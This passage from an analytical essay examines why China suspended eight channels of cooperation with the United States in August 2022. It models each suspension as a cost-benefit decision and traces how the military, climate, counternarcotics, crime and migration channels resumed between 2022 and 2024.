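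All four motives were probably at work, but a longer list would have served any of them as well or better. To understand why China stopped at eight measures, we have to look at what it would lose from each halt.

### The suspension condition

We can put the calculation in one line. A government suspends a channel when

V + C > L + R

V is the value of sending the signal to audiences at home and abroad. C is the concession the government expects in return for resuming, discounted by the chance that it never comes. L is the government's own loss from the halt, and R is the harm to its reputation as a partner. This is a simplification that treats the government as a single decision-maker, considers each channel separately, and adds quantities that nobody has measured. It is more useful for comparing channels than for predicting what will happen to any one.

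For the Theater Commanders Talk, L was close to zero because no talks were taking place. R was also small, since hardly anyone outside the two militaries had heard of them. C cannot have been large, because Washington had wanted the call for nearly a year without offering anything that persuaded Beijing to take it. But the right-hand side was so small that even a weak signal was worth sending.

China had more to lose by suspending the climate talks. It would lose some influence over American climate policy, and Blinken, speaking in Manila, tried to make R as large as possible by telling developing countries that they were the victims. Beijing limited that damage by staying in the multilateral negotiations. But V was also high, because the Americans had been so public about how much they valued the talks. When a government insists that a dialogue is too important to suspend, it increases the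 damage to the other side's reputation from suspending it, but it also makes suspension more valuable as a signal and perhaps lets the other side demand more for resuming. Which effect is larger varies from case to case.

The audit inspections, which Beijing left off the list, give the opposite result. L was the possibility that Chinese companies would lose access to American stock markets, and regulators had already made one of the three findings required for a ban. C was close to zero or worse, because the law required American regulators to impose the ban rather than offer concessions to avoid it. A halt would certainly have sent a signal, but it would have hurt Chinese firms.

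The condition fits these cases partly because we are assigning the values after seeing the result. It would be weaker if Beijing had halted something it plainly needed more than Washington did. Legal assistance comes closest to such a case, since the ministry suspended it even though Chinese prosecutors presumably want evidence from the United States too.

Ketian Zhang, a political scientist at George Mason University, offers a fuller theory of Chinese coercion in *China's Gambit* (2023). The book covers disputes since 1990 over territory, Taiwan and Tibet, and finds that China coerces other countries less often than its rhetoric might suggest, and is selective about its targets, timing and tools. In her "cost-balancing" theory, the need for a reputation for resolve and the economic cost of acting matter most. The need for a reputation for resolve belongs with V, and the economic cost with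 L. Her "reputation" is different from R, because the same act can strengthen a government's reputation for resolve and damage its reputation for reliability.

She uses the theory to explain why China punished France and Germany after their leaders met the Dalai Lama in 2007 and 2008, but not Australia, whose leader met him in 2008. She argues that China had a greater need to show resolve in Europe, because other governments there might have followed their example. China's handling of the Gingrich precedent in 2022 suggests a similar worry. Wang Yi said that an old mistake was no excuse for repeating it. Letting a second visit pass would have made a third harder to oppose.

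Zhang asks whether and how China coerces a given country, whereas the suspension condition is about which channels it cuts once it has decided to respond. The audit agreement fits both accounts, because in each the economic cost restrains Beijing. Zhang also argues that China has used military coercion less as it has grown stronger, and has relied mainly on other tools. That describes its treatment of the United States in August 2022, but not its treatment of Taiwan. The exercises were also meant for the United States to see, so counting only the measures aimed directly at Washington understates the pressure Beijing was applying.

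## Military channels from cancellation to return, 2022 to 2024

The two defence ministers, Wei Fenghe and Lloyd Austin, met in Cambodia in November 2022, within four months of the August list. That same month, Biden and Xi held a summit in Bali and agreed to restart high-level communication, and Blinken was due in Beijing in early February 2023 to follow up. None of the three cancelled dialogues had resumed, but every earlier Chinese freeze of military contacts whose end date is known had lasted a year or less, and this one seemed to be following the same pattern.

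### The balloon

On 28 January 2023 the US military detected a Chinese balloon over Alaska. It drifted across Canada, re-entered American airspace over Idaho on 31 January, and became national news the next day, when people on an airliner saw it over Montana. The Pentagon called it a surveillance balloon, while Beijing said it was a civilian weather airship that had blown off course.

The Carnegie Endowment for International Peace (2026) reconstructed the episode from interviews with 33 former Biden officials. Its account therefore leans towards the American view, though it supports part of Beijing's version. The balloon had probably been heading for Guam when unseasonable winds carried it north, and Pentagon officials soon concluded that its route was an accident. But its operators continued the mission and were ready to collect intelligence on nuclear missile sites in Montana. An American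 fighter shot it down off South Carolina on 4 February.

Washington broke off contact first, when Blinken postponed his trip on 3 February. He called the balloon "detrimental to the substantive discussions" he had planned. He had wanted to go, but officials feared that he might be toasting Wang Yi in Beijing while the balloon passed over Washington. The next day, immediately after the United States shot down the balloon, Austin asked for a secure call with Wei, and China refused. Tan Kefei, a spokesman for the Chinese defence ministry, said that the American action had "failed to create a proper atmosphere for dialogue", according to The Washington Times (2023). Each government said that the other's conduct had spoiled the setting for talks, and neither claimed that talks would have been useless.

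The refused call was the more serious of the two. Blinken's visit could wait, and it took place four and a half months later, on 18 June. Defence chiefs have a telephone link mainly so that they can talk during an incident, and this incident was largely an accident. Carnegie sees the refusal as an example of how China's military leaders are unable to speak on politically sensitive matters. If that is right, more telephone lines would not help much, because the officers at the Chinese end lack permission to talk. The two governments did keep some contact through working-level channels, where Chinese officials told the Americans that the balloon was off course and asked them not to overreact by shooting it down.

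Chinese officials then stopped meeting Nicholas Burns, the US ambassador, for about three months. "China turns access on and off as punishment or reward," he told Carnegie. Civilian contacts recovered first. Sullivan met Wang Yi in Vienna on 10 and 11 May, and by the end of August the US secretaries of state, treasury and commerce had visited Beijing, but the military channels were still closed.

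### Sanctions on a defence minister

In March 2023 General Li Shangfu succeeded Wei as defence minister. The United States had sanctioned him in 2018 for overseeing a purchase of Russian weapons. In early May Austin proposed meeting him at the Shangri-La Dialogue, an annual defence conference in Singapore, at the start of June. According to BNN Bloomberg, Beijing had demanded that Washington lift the sanctions before any such meeting. Beijing formally declined the proposal in late May.

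American officials replied that the sanctions did not prevent Austin from doing official business with Li, as TRT World's *China defence chief Li turns down meeting with US counterpart* (2023) reported. They were legally correct, but they did not address China's objection that a minister who meets the government that sanctioned him appears to accept the sanctions. China's Foreign Ministry said that Washington must "correct its mistaken actions", a phrase it had also used in August 2022.

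Unlike a demand to stop playing the "Taiwan card", the formula this time referred to a specific step, lifting the sanctions, that Washington could have taken and Beijing could have checked. But we can't tell whether lifting them would have reopened the military channels. The sanctions are a good explanation for one missed meeting but not for the rest of the freeze, because Admiral Aquilino's requests to speak to China's regional commanders had gone unanswered since long before Li became minister and continued to go unanswered after he lost the post.

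On 3 June, while both ministers were in Singapore, a Chinese warship cut across the path of an American destroyer in the Taiwan Strait. Li defended the manoeuvre in his speech the next day.

The dispute over Li ended without a concession from either side. Beijing removed him in late October 2023, during a wave of corruption cases described in the U.S. Department of Defense's *Senior Defense Official Briefs on 2024 China Military Power Report* (2024). On 15 November, Biden and Xi met at Woodside, California, and agreed to resume military communication at all levels. They also reached agreements on drugs and on holding talks about AI.

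### How the channels came back

Talks between the most senior officers resumed first. General Charles Brown, who had succeeded Mark Milley as chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff, held a video call with General Liu Zhenli on 21 December, according to a US embassy text reposted in Redian News' *2024年度美中防务政策协调会谈简报* (2024). Beijing had not included this channel in its list of cancelled channels, but had let it lapse.

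The Defense Policy Coordination Talks (DPCT) resumed at the Pentagon on 8 January 2024, with Michael Chase again leading the American side. The Washington Times (2024) reported that PLA officials used the meeting to demand fewer American operations in the South China Sea. In April, 18 officials from each side met in Honolulu under the Military Maritime Consultative Agreement (MMCA), according to CNN (2024). The theater commanders' call came last, on 9 September, when Admiral Samuel Paparo, Aquilino's successor, spoke with General Wu Yanan of the Southern Theater Command.

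The table gives the time lost, rounded to whole months, counted both from Beijing's announcement of 5 August 2022 and from the last time the two sides had used the channel.

| Channel | Last used before the freeze | Resumed | Months from 5 August 2022 | Months from last use |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chiefs' call (not on the list) | – | 21 December 2023 | 17 | – |
| DPCT | 28–29 September 2021 | 8–9 January 2024 | 17 | 27 |
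| MMCA meetings | 14–16 December 2021 | 3–4 April 2024 | 20 | 28 |
| Theater commanders' call | Requests unanswered from 2021 | 9 September 2024 | 25 | 36 or more |

The last figure in the table is uncertain. In March 2023, Aquilino said he had been waiting for a year and a half. By October, only seven months later, he said two and a half years, according to Air & Space Forces Magazine's *‘Lives Are at Risk’*. The later statement would put the gap at about 41 months. News reports also disagree about what contact came before the call. Bloomberg (2024) described it as the first since China suspended such talks over Pelosi's visit, while The Maritime Executive's *U.S. and Chinese Military Leaders Meet to Defuse S. China Sea Tensions* said that the American and Chinese commanders for the South China Sea had never spoken directly before.

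All three cancelled channels stayed shut for longer after the announcement than the longest earlier Chinese freeze, which lasted 12 months. Pelosi's visit may not explain the whole delay, because a new dispute can prolong a freeze if it begins before talks resume. The ministers' meeting in Cambodia and Blinken's planned trip suggest that relations were recovering by January 2023, and the balloon then gave Beijing a new reason to refuse talks. Without the balloon, the dialogues could plausibly have returned months earlier, though nothing on the public record proves it.

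The two regular dialogues had each met about once a year, so each missed only about two sessions during the long suspension. Both met twice in 2024, with the DPCT's second round in Beijing in September and the maritime officers' second meeting in Qingdao, a Chinese port, in November.

Apart from the commanders' call, the channels resumed from the top down, with the presidents first, then the chiefs, then policy officials, and then the officers who discuss safety at sea. The Center for Naval Analyses had described this order in 1999 as the Chinese preference. Its drawback is that the people who handle near-collisions have to wait until everyone above them has resumed talks.

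The commanders' call took ten months to arrange after Woodside, although Smith (2024), in *Readout of Commander U.S. Indo-Pacific Command call with PLA Southern Theater Commander*, described it as a "deliverable" from that summit. Wu's area was tense during those months. In June 2024, Chinese coast guards carrying knives and an axe boarded a boat from the Philippines, an American ally, near Second Thomas Shoal in the South China Sea. Wu and Paparo met in person later in September, after the call, at a conference of defence chiefs in Hawaii, according to Brookings (2024). But Aquilino had also asked to speak to the head of the Eastern Theater Command, who is responsible for the forces facing Taiwan and was not on the September call. The call therefore did not restore the channel that the two militaries would most need in a crisis over Taiwan.

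### Counting risky intercepts

Fighter pilots routinely intercept foreign military aircraft near their country's airspace to identify them, and most intercepts are safe. In October 2023 the Pentagon said that it had recorded more than 180 cases of "coercive and risky" Chinese behaviour towards American aircraft since the autumn of 2021, more than in the previous decade. It counted roughly another 100 against allies and partners. Ely Ratner, an assistant secretary of defense, said that in the 180 cases Chinese pilots had flown recklessly, come too close or too fast, fired flares, or released chaff, the metallic strips that confuse radar. In one case, an armed Chinese fighter flew within 30 feet of an American plane and stayed there for about 15 minutes. The exact test for "risky" is classified, but the Pentagon says it has not changed.

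The total works out at seven or eight cases a month. On 18 December 2023 Aquilino told reporters that unsafe intercepts had dropped off, and KTVZ's *China’s unsafe interceptions of US military aircraft have dropped off* dates the change to the two months after a night-time intercept of an American B-52 bomber in late October. A year later the U.S. Department of Defense's *2024 China Military Power Report* (2024) said that the PLA had "reduced" such intercepts since late 2023 compared with the previous two years, though its public summary gave no number.

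The published count of 180 does not show whether the freeze made the skies more dangerous or the talks made them safer. It starts about ten months before Beijing cancelled anything and is not broken down by month, so nobody outside the Pentagon can tell from it whether the rate rose after August 2022.

The timing also shows that the talks cannot have started the fall, though they may have helped it last. Aquilino announced the fall three days before the chiefs' call and more than three months before the maritime officers met, so it began before any of the channels reopened.

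A political decision in Beijing probably led to both the safer flying and the return to talks. Ratner called the intercepts a "centralized and concerted campaign". If he was right, the leaders who ordered the campaign could also call it off, and the weeks before a summit were a sensible time to do so. The Pentagon reported that the PLA's unsafe manoeuvres near allied forces continued, which also suggests a political decision, since pilots who had become more careful in general would presumably have been more careful around everyone. Embarrassment may have had some effect too, because the Pentagon had released photographs and videos of the intercepts on 17 October.

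Another possibility is that there were fewer American planes to intercept. Aquilino said his freedom of navigation operations, which assert the right to use waters and airspace that China claims, "have been consistent", according to BNN Bloomberg (2023). That makes a large cut in American activity less likely, but his remark may not have covered surveillance flights.

### What the talks are worth

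American officials mainly defend these channels as a way to prevent accidents. Hong Kong Free Press (2023) quoted Ratner as saying that risky flying "can cause accidents, and dangerous accidents can lead to inadvertent conflict". Aquilino pointed to the Hainan collision of 2001, which killed the Chinese pilot. Former officials told Carnegie that the restored meetings let them complain about particular intercepts by inexperienced Chinese pilots and argue against a Chinese belief that Washington was trying to provoke a war over Taiwan. They made the modest claim that the channels had "tactical" value.

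Beijing believes the danger comes from the American presence and that safety talks make that presence easier to sustain. Asked in Singapore in 2023 about measures to manage encounters at sea and in the air, Li replied that talks between the militaries were not the answer and told Western countries to "mind your own business". Michigan Public (2023) reported that he said the surest way to avoid such encounters was for foreign warships and military planes to keep their distance from China. He also accused the United States of using freedom of navigation to exercise "hegemony of navigation". According to Carnegie, Chinese officials privately told their American counterparts that better crisis channels would embolden the United States to act more aggressively.

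This argument is coherent. If the risk of a collision helps keep American aircraft away from the Chinese coast, then rules that reduce the risk also weaken the deterrent, so a state that wants the patrols to end has a reason to keep them somewhat dangerous.

However, the events of 2021 to 2023 are poor evidence for it. The PLA made more than 180 dangerous intercepts of American planes while refusing most contact, and Aquilino reported no cut in his operations. Beijing returned to the talks in 2024 without having won any disclosed reduction in patrols. Chinese crews are also in danger, as the 2001 collision showed.

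The American case also has a weakness, because American officials usually defend hotlines and regular maritime meetings together, although the two serve different purposes. A hotline helps only if someone answers, and Chinese commanders did not answer in 2001 or during the balloon episode. The MMCA meetings are supposed to make accidents rarer by getting both sides used to the same rules, and they can do this even if nobody answers a call after an accident. The case for protecting the meetings is therefore stronger than the case for protecting the hotlines.

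Carnegie offers another explanation for Chinese reluctance: officers are protecting their careers, a motive that has little to do with strategy. An officer who raises a complaint with the Americans and then sees them carry on as before may look weak or ineffective to his superiors, so declining the meeting is safer. If this matters much, even a leadership that wanted more contact would have to push its officers into it, which may be part of why the channels revived only after Xi agreed in person.

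### A refusal in Laos

Austin spoke by video with Li's successor, Admiral Dong Jun, on 16 April 2024 and met him in Singapore on 31 May. The Pentagon proposed another meeting that November in Vientiane, Laos, where both men were due to attend a meeting of defence ministers, but Dong declined.

China's stated reason was American arms sales to Taiwan. In late October Washington had announced sales of radars worth up to $828 million and air defence systems worth up to $1.16 billion. But Robertson (2024) reports in *China defense minister declines US meeting, breaking military talks* that this explanation came from a senior American defence official, who did not think it was sincere. The official noted that China had previously cited sanctions, the balloon and Pelosi's visit as reasons not to talk. The Institute for the Study of War (2024) also attributed the refusal to the arms sales.

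A government angry about arms sales can still choose a response that does itself little harm, though the official's doubts are understandable. The Qingdao sessions took place from 6 to 8 November, after the sales were announced and about two weeks before the ministers' meeting in Laos. Xi met Biden in Peru on 16 November. If Beijing was punishing Washington for the sales, it refused only the defence ministers' meeting and went ahead with the safety talks and the summit.

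The refusal of that meeting was visible and Beijing lost little by it, so in the suspension condition its signalling value was fair and L was very small. China's defence minister sits outside the military chain of command and runs a ministry with little influence. For that reason, the Pentagon had long wanted Austin to see the senior vice chairman of the Central Military Commission, the party body that commands the PLA.

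The maritime officers kept meeting. They gathered in Honolulu in November 2025 for a working group and a plenary session, according to U.S. Indo-Pacific Command's *The United States Indo-Pacific Command hosted representatives from the People's Liberation Army* (2025).

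## Climate, drug, crime and migration cooperation, 2022 to 2024

Climate talks, the last item on the August list, were the first to resume. By 16 November 2022, just over three months after Beijing suspended the talks, the two envoys were formally negotiating again. The working group they had been preparing did not start work for another fourteen months.

### What the envoys had planned

The two governments issued the *U.S.-China Joint Glasgow Declaration on Enhancing Climate Action in the 2020s* (2021) about two months after Wang Yi's "oasis" warning. In it, they said they would set up a working group that would meet regularly. Their most specific promises concerned methane, a greenhouse gas that traps much more heat than carbon dioxide but leaves the air sooner. They planned to meet about it in the first half of 2022. The United States had already announced a methane plan, and China said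 it intended to write one before COP27, the UN climate conference due in Egypt in November 2022.

Accounts differ on whether the working group existed by August 2022. Argus Media's *China halts US climate talks as Taiwan fallout worsens* (2022) reports that Kerry praised its work on methane in late May. But China Dialogue's *The implications of the US and China suspending climate cooperation* (2022) lists the group's launch among the activities Beijing stopped, along with September meetings on methane, forestry, clean energy and cities. Kerry was perhaps referring to the envoys' own teams, which had been in constant contact. Xie said they had met 31 times by video and four times in person in a single year.

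The experts China Dialogue consulted disagreed about how much damage the suspension would do. Thom Woodroofe, a former climate diplomat, called the climate "the biggest loser" and pointed out that Biden and Xi had personally endorsed the envoys' work a week before. Belinda Schäpe, of the think tank E3G, said that the bilateral talks had made little progress since Glasgow, and that competition between the two countries in clean technology could do the world a lot of good. Li Shuo, then at Greenpeace, thought that each country's domestic policy mattered most, but said that earlier exchanges had helped bring about the Paris agreement and had played some part in China's decision to aim for carbon neutrality.

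These views are compatible. Talks can produce nothing for nine months and still make a rare large agreement possible, as they did before the Paris Agreement. The suspension put at risk the chance of another such agreement, which is harder to measure than a cancelled meeting.

Xie held the United States "fully responsible" for the suspension and said that China was still contributing to the global climate process, according to Caixin's *China’s Climate Envoy Blames U.S. for Beijing’s Decision to Halt Climate Talks* (2022). China did continue to take part, and Xie negotiated at COP27. Carbon Brief's *US and China restart climate talks* reports that when countries argued over whether the final text should mention the goal of limiting warming to 1.5C, he said they should follow the Paris agreement and the previous year's Glasgow decision.

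### From Bali to Sunnylands

Kerry and Xie also talked in Egypt, at first informally, without agendas, notes or decisions (Climate Home News' *Biden and Xi unshackle Cop27 climate teams to formalise talks*). Kerry had said in October that formal talks could resume only if Biden and Xi agreed to them (E&E News' *Biden’s thaw with China could shape the climate talks*).

The two presidents met in Bali on 14 November. The American summary said they had "agreed to empower key senior officials" to keep talking about climate change and other subjects, and the Chinese one said both countries would work for the success of COP27. Neither summary said the suspension was over. The next day, S&P Global's *US, China agree to facilitate COP27 success, but differences remain* (2022) reported that China had still not resumed climate talks with the United States outside the conference. On 16 November, CNN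 (2022) asked Kerry whether formal talks had restarted, and he answered, "Yes, we are talking."

Beijing announced the suspension publicly, then let it lapse without saying so. A government that never announces the end of a freeze does not have to explain at home what it got in exchange for resuming talks. But an unannounced resumption is hard for everyone else to date, and it is easy to reverse.

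Relations soured again after the balloon episode of February 2023. Xie also suffered a stroke at some point in these months, so politics may not explain all of the delay in climate talks that followed. But contact on climate continued. By the spring, Kerry and Xie had held talks by video and Beijing had invited Kerry to visit, as Dewey Sim reported in the South China Morning Post. The PLA was refusing most American requests for contact at the time, so Beijing was evidently more willing to talk about climate than about military matters.

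Kerry was in Beijing from 16 to 19 July 2023. Schonhardt (2023), in *Kerry’s visit to China ends with no major agreements*, reports him saying he had come to "unstick what has been stuck for almost a year", meaning the in-person talks. He also called it the first in-person meeting since August 2022, but he had met Xie in Egypt since then, so he presumably meant the first full round of bilateral talks.

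Kerry used the trip to repeat his old argument that climate should be handled apart from the two countries' other disputes, telling Vice-President Han Zheng that it was a "free-standing" challenge. But he also told reporters that the talks had to cope with political "externalities", including Taiwan, according to VOA's *US Envoy John Kerry* (2023). He left without a joint statement. He also got no commitment to start the working group, according to the Asia Society's *Decentering the U.S.-China Relationship in the Climate Agenda*, and Xi said in a speech during the visit that China alone would set the pace of its climate policy.

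CSIS's *Assessing Special Envoy Kerry’s Visit to China* reported "no visible progress on climate" between the suspension and the visit, although the two sides had formally resumed talks eight months before Kerry arrived.

Kerry and Xie met at Sunnylands, an estate in California, from 4 to 7 November 2023. On 14 November, the day before Biden and Xi met at Woodside, the two governments published the *Sunnylands Statement on Enhancing Cooperation to Address the Climate Crisis* (2023). The statement put the working group into operation under the two envoys, began technical cooperation on methane, revived a forum on energy efficiency and set a goal of at least five large carbon capture projects in each country by 2030. Both governments also said their 2035 climate targets would cover the whole economy and all greenhouse gases.

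The statement mentions both countries' national methane plans, so by then China had written the plan it had meant to finish before COP27. We can't blame the suspension for the delay, because Xie had said during COP27 that the plan was nearly ready, and China could have finished it without American help.

The working group first met by video on 12 January 2024, according to China Daily's *New envoy named as China, US launch climate action group* (2024), about sixteen months after the planned launch that Beijing had called off. Xie then retired because of his health, and John Podesta took over from Kerry. The group met in Washington on 8 and 9 May, according to Tsinghua University's *Readout on Meeting of the U.S.-China Working Group on Enhancing Climate Action*, and in Beijing from 4 to 6 September. Xinhua's *China, U.S. hold meeting on enhancing climate action* (2024) calls the September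 session the second, presumably because Chinese officials did not count the video launch. The September session is the group's last known meeting, and the Biden administration left office four months later.

No public document shows Washington paying for any of this. If Beijing asked for something in return, it did not get anything visible.

### Drug cooperation before August 2022

Drug cooperation had a longer history than the climate talks and was in worse condition when Beijing suspended it. Daniel Baldwin, who worked in China for the US Drug Enforcement Administration (DEA), describes its better years in *What Will It Take for the US and China to Slow Fentanyl*. He organised the first meeting of a joint drug intelligence group in Beijing in October 2002. The next year the two countries' investigators broke up a heroin network that ran from Fujian, a province in south-eastern China, to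 the United States. In 2005 the governments signed an agreement on joint investigations that is still in force.

Baldwin explains that heroin was a simple case because it was illegal in both countries, but fentanyl was harder. Until 2019, Chinese firms and brokers shipped fentanyl directly to American buyers. In May of that year, after long American pressure, China put the whole class of fentanyl drugs under control, and direct shipments almost stopped. Chinese sellers then began selling Mexican criminal groups precursors, the chemicals used to make the drug. Many precursors also have ordinary industrial uses and were legal to sell in China.

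Cooperation faded from about this point, though the sources date the decline differently. Joint investigations led to convictions of fentanyl traffickers in 2019, according to the German Marshall Fund's *China's Role in the US Fentanyl Crisis*. Baldwin says the slowdown began around 2020 and blames the worsening relationship, the pandemic and Washington's growing use of indictments and sanctions, which made joint work harder. Vanda Felbab-Brown, who studies illegal economies at the Brookings Institution, puts the start earlier. In Brookings' *China and synthetic drugs*, written in 2022 before Pelosi's trip, she said China had not acted since 2018 on American indictments of Chinese traffickers or on American intelligence about them.

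So on 5 August Beijing suspended counternarcotics cooperation that was already barely working, just as it cancelled a commanders' call that had not been arranged. Felbab-Brown nevertheless thinks the announcement made a difference. In testimony published by Brookings (2024), she said that for the following year and a half China deliberately failed to enforce its own rules against the networks that exported precursors and laundered money for Mexican cartels. Intent is difficult to prove because enforcement had been weak before the suspension.

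Some counternarcotics contact may have survived the suspension. Xinhua's *Chinese court sentences men in case solved through China-U.S. counternarcotics cooperation* (2026) reports that in August 2026 a court in Wuhan sent a father and son to prison for illegally selling 123 batches of controlled stimulants, in a case that began with a DEA tip to the Ministry of Public Security in 2023. It does not give the month of the tip. If the tip arrived before mid-November 2023, American agents were still passing information to China during the suspension, and someone there kept it.

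### Overdose deaths

American deaths from synthetic opioids, mostly fentanyl, peaked at 77,695 in the twelve months from July 2022, almost exactly the first year of the freeze. They fell to about 37,393 in 2025, according to the Congressional Research Service's *China Primer* (2026). The evidence does not support blaming the suspension for the peak. Overdose deaths from all drugs were already at 106,699 in 2021 and rose by less than 1% in 2022. Felbab-Brown also warns against judging Chinese cooperation by American deaths, because a change in supply takes months or years to reach users, and because the cartels keep stocks of precursors and can buy more in India or elsewhere.

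The research closest to this question is a January 2026 paper in *Science*, which Baldwin summarises. It found that Chinese controls and enforcement may have caused a shortage that weakened street fentanyl, which may have reduced deaths. This suggests what Chinese action can achieve, but it doesn't show that the freeze caused any deaths. Chinese enforcement had already begun to decline before August 2022.

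### The price of restarting

Biden and Xi agreed at Woodside on 15 November 2023 to restart drug cooperation. In return, Washington removed the Institute of Forensic Science, a Chinese police laboratory, from the Entity List. This is the Commerce Department's list of foreign bodies to which exports need a licence. The United States had listed the institute for complicity in human rights abuses in Xinjiang, the region in western China where most Uyghurs live. Beijing had long wanted it off the list, according to Brookings.

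This is the only disclosed concession Washington made for any of the eight measures. It was a specific act, unlike anything Beijing's spokespeople had demanded in August 2022.

Whether the trade was a bad one for Washington depends partly on how the listing and the drug work were connected. If they were unrelated, Washington gave up a human rights penalty to get help with drugs, which is also linkage, and Beijing learned that suspending cooperation can win concessions. But a police forensic laboratory is a natural partner in drug cases, and Chinese officials now list the exchange of drug-testing techniques among the two countries' areas of cooperation. Keeping the laboratory on an export blacklist would have been awkward, so Washington may have been removing an obstacle to the cooperation it was asking for. Both readings are plausible, and Beijing could conclude that suspending cooperation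 works even if American officials meant to remove an obstacle.

The new counternarcotics working group met in Beijing on 30 January 2024. China promised to control exports of pill presses, the machines that traffickers use to make counterfeit tablets, and to help trace laundered money, two things it had refused to do for years. Representatives of Chinese banks attended side meetings. But Chinese officials cautioned that there would be few arrests, and that they could not prosecute people for selling chemicals that Chinese law did not control.

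The US Drug Enforcement Administration (DEA) closed its offices in Shanghai and Guangzhou in 2024 but kept those in Beijing and Hong Kong. The Congressional Research Service notes that the DEA gave no public explanation for the closures, although the DEA's head reportedly told staff that resources were limited.

### Felbab-Brown's case and Beijing's reply

Felbab-Brown argues that China uses police cooperation as a strategic tool, helping governments with which it has or wants good relations and refusing those with which relations are deteriorating. When China halted drug cooperation in 2022, she told a Brookings podcast, "it acted very much according to its standard script." She says that China imposed controls on fentanyl in 2019 because it expected Trump to lower tariffs, that it later expected less strategic competition from Biden, and that it lost interest when it got neither. She also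 cites Australia, whose police set up a productive joint task force with China in 2015. That cooperation dwindled as relations worsened. According to another of her Brookings studies, Washington has tried through three administrations to separate drug cooperation from the rest of the relationship, but China has not accepted this.

The timing fits her account well, but what brought China back is less clear. In 2024 she credited both Beijing's wish to steady the relationship and tough American diplomacy. Nearly 100 countries had joined an American-led coalition against synthetic drugs in July 2023 while China stayed out, and two months later Washington added China to its public list of major drug-producing and transit countries. The Justice Department also brought new indictments against sellers of precursors. Her earlier article had predicted that indictments and sanctions would only make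 China more defensive unless the wider relationship improved. The relationship did improve in 2023, so both her accounts can be right, but in that case we can't tell how much the pressure contributed.

Chinese officials reply that the United States is responsible for its own opioid crisis, that the core problem is American demand for drugs, and that China has been generous in helping. They describe punitive tariffs as a "heavy blow" to cooperation. Wei Xiaojun, who heads the Ministry of Public Security's narcotics bureau, said in June 2026 that drug control should rest on "mutual respect and trust" (ECNS, *China, U.S. keeping drug control on a steady track*, 2026). Beijing has also maintained that police cannot act against unregulated precursors because the law permits them.

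American demand matters, and American officials could not solve the drug problem by policing Chinese exporters alone. But demand does not explain why China suspended cooperation in August 2022, because it was just as high in July, when cooperation was formally still on. Chinese officials tend to describe the cooperation as a favour, even when it is going well, and if it is a favour, China also feels free to withdraw it.

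The legal argument has grown weaker. In August 2026 Chinese police working with the FBI arrested 21 people and seized precursors that were not on the controlled list, according to Xinhua's *China, U.S. make fresh headway in counternarcotics cooperation* (2026). The chemicals were for synthetic cannabinoids rather than fentanyl, and the article does not give the charges. But the case supports Felbab-Brown's view that a country with China's police powers can act against uncontrolled chemicals when it wants to.

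Some Chinese experts also want to protect drug cooperation from other disputes. Zha, in *Synthetic opioids management in Sino–American relations*, effectively argues for compartmentalization, saying that cooperation should stay consistent whatever happens in trade and on other issues.

The second Trump administration instead tied drug cooperation to trade. It imposed a 10% tariff on Chinese goods over fentanyl in February 2025 and later raised it to 20%. On 30 October 2025, Trump and Xi agreed to lower US tariffs in exchange for tighter Chinese drug controls, War on the Rocks reported, and in November China restricted exports of 13 precursors to North America. China still restricted more chemicals after the Supreme Court struck down the tariffs in February 2026, but it did so around Trump's summits with Xi in May and September.

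### Crime and migration

The other three civilian measures are harder to track, because none had regular meetings that could resume. The United States resumed deportation flights to China in 2024, roughly two years after Beijing stopped cooperating on repatriation. The flights are the clearest sign that China had started taking its citizens back.

Cooperation against transnational crime resumed at least partly through cooperation on drugs, since the money laundering promises of January 2024 fall under both headings. By 2026 the work against crime had widened. Chinese, American and Emirati police raided nine fraud centres in a joint operation and caught 276 suspects. The United States handed two suspects to China, and China returned an American wanted for violent crimes. In July the FBI's director, Kash Patel, met the minister of public security in Beijing. These details come from Xinhua,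 which has a strong incentive to present the cooperation as a success, though the handovers and the visit by the FBI's director would be hard to invent.

Legal assistance, which is more formal than passing on a tip, is the measure with the least evidence that it has resumed. The joint cases of 2026 may not have needed it, because each country arrested suspects on its own soil. Wei's list of eight areas of drug cooperation, in Global Times' *Chinese authorities solve multiple drug cases based on US-provided intelligence* (2026), includes joint investigations and the return of fugitives but not legal assistance. Prosecutors may have resumed it quietly, but neither government seems to have said so.

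### The order of return

The table follows the order of the list that China's Ministry of Foreign Affairs published. Months are measured from 5 August 2022 and rounded to the nearest month. "Price" means a concession that Washington made in public.

| Measure | Return | Months lost | Price | State since |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Theater Commanders Talk | 9 September 2024 | 25 | None | The 2024 call left out the command facing Taiwan |
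| Defense Policy Coordination Talks | 8 January 2024 | 17 | None | Second round in September 2024 |
| Maritime safety (MMCA) meetings | 3 April 2024 | 20 | None | Still meeting in November 2025 |
| Repatriation of migrants | Deportation flights in 2024 | About 24 | None | Unclear; China also works with US immigration officers on drug fugitives |
| Legal assistance | No announced return | Unknown | None | Unclear |
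| Transnational crime | No announced return; partly through the drug talks of January 2024 | At least 18 | None | Joint fraud raids in 2026 |
| Counternarcotics | Agreed 15 November 2023; working group 30 January 2024 | 15 to agreement, 18 to first meeting | Forensic institute off the Entity List | Joint cases and a drug intelligence meeting in 2026 |
| Climate change | Formal talks 16 November 2022; working group 12 January 2024 | 3 to talks, 17 to first meeting | None | Working group last known to meet in September 2024 |

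The climate talks resumed first, a full year before any of the others. The drug talks came next, then the defence policy talks and the maritime meetings. The commanders' call was the last to resume among those with a firm resumption date.

Under the suspension condition, V + C > L + R, a channel should return once the signal and the hoped-for concession are worth less to Beijing than its own losses and the harm to its reputation. The climate talks fit this pattern. By mid-November 2022, Beijing had sent its signal and the party congress was over, while the governments that Blinken had called the victims were gathered at COP27, where refusing to talk would have looked worst. The commanders' call also fits, because Beijing lost almost nothing by staying silent and so had little reason to hurry.

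The other term, C, explains the case of drugs. The United States badly wanted help with fentanyl and could offer something specific in return, so China had a reason to wait. That reason disappeared once the United States delisted the institute, and by then the American coalition and the public listing had also made waiting more damaging to China's reputation.

The maritime meetings and legal assistance fit less well. Chinese crews are at risk in a collision, so China should have wanted the maritime meetings back sooner than the policy talks, but the maritime meetings resumed three months after the policy talks did. Chinese prosecutors also want evidence from abroad, yet legal assistance has not visibly resumed. Both cases are weak evidence. The two sides plan their other military meetings at the policy talks, so those talks more or less had to come first, and the record on legal assistance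 is thin.

A more serious problem is that the channels resumed in clusters. The defence policy talks resumed on 8 January 2024, the climate group first met on 12 January and the drug group on 30 January. These channels differed widely in what China stood to lose by halting them and what it could hope to get in return for resuming them, so separate decisions about each are unlikely to have brought all three back within about three weeks. Their common factor was the Woodside summit two months earlier. The early return of climate talks also came two days after a summit.

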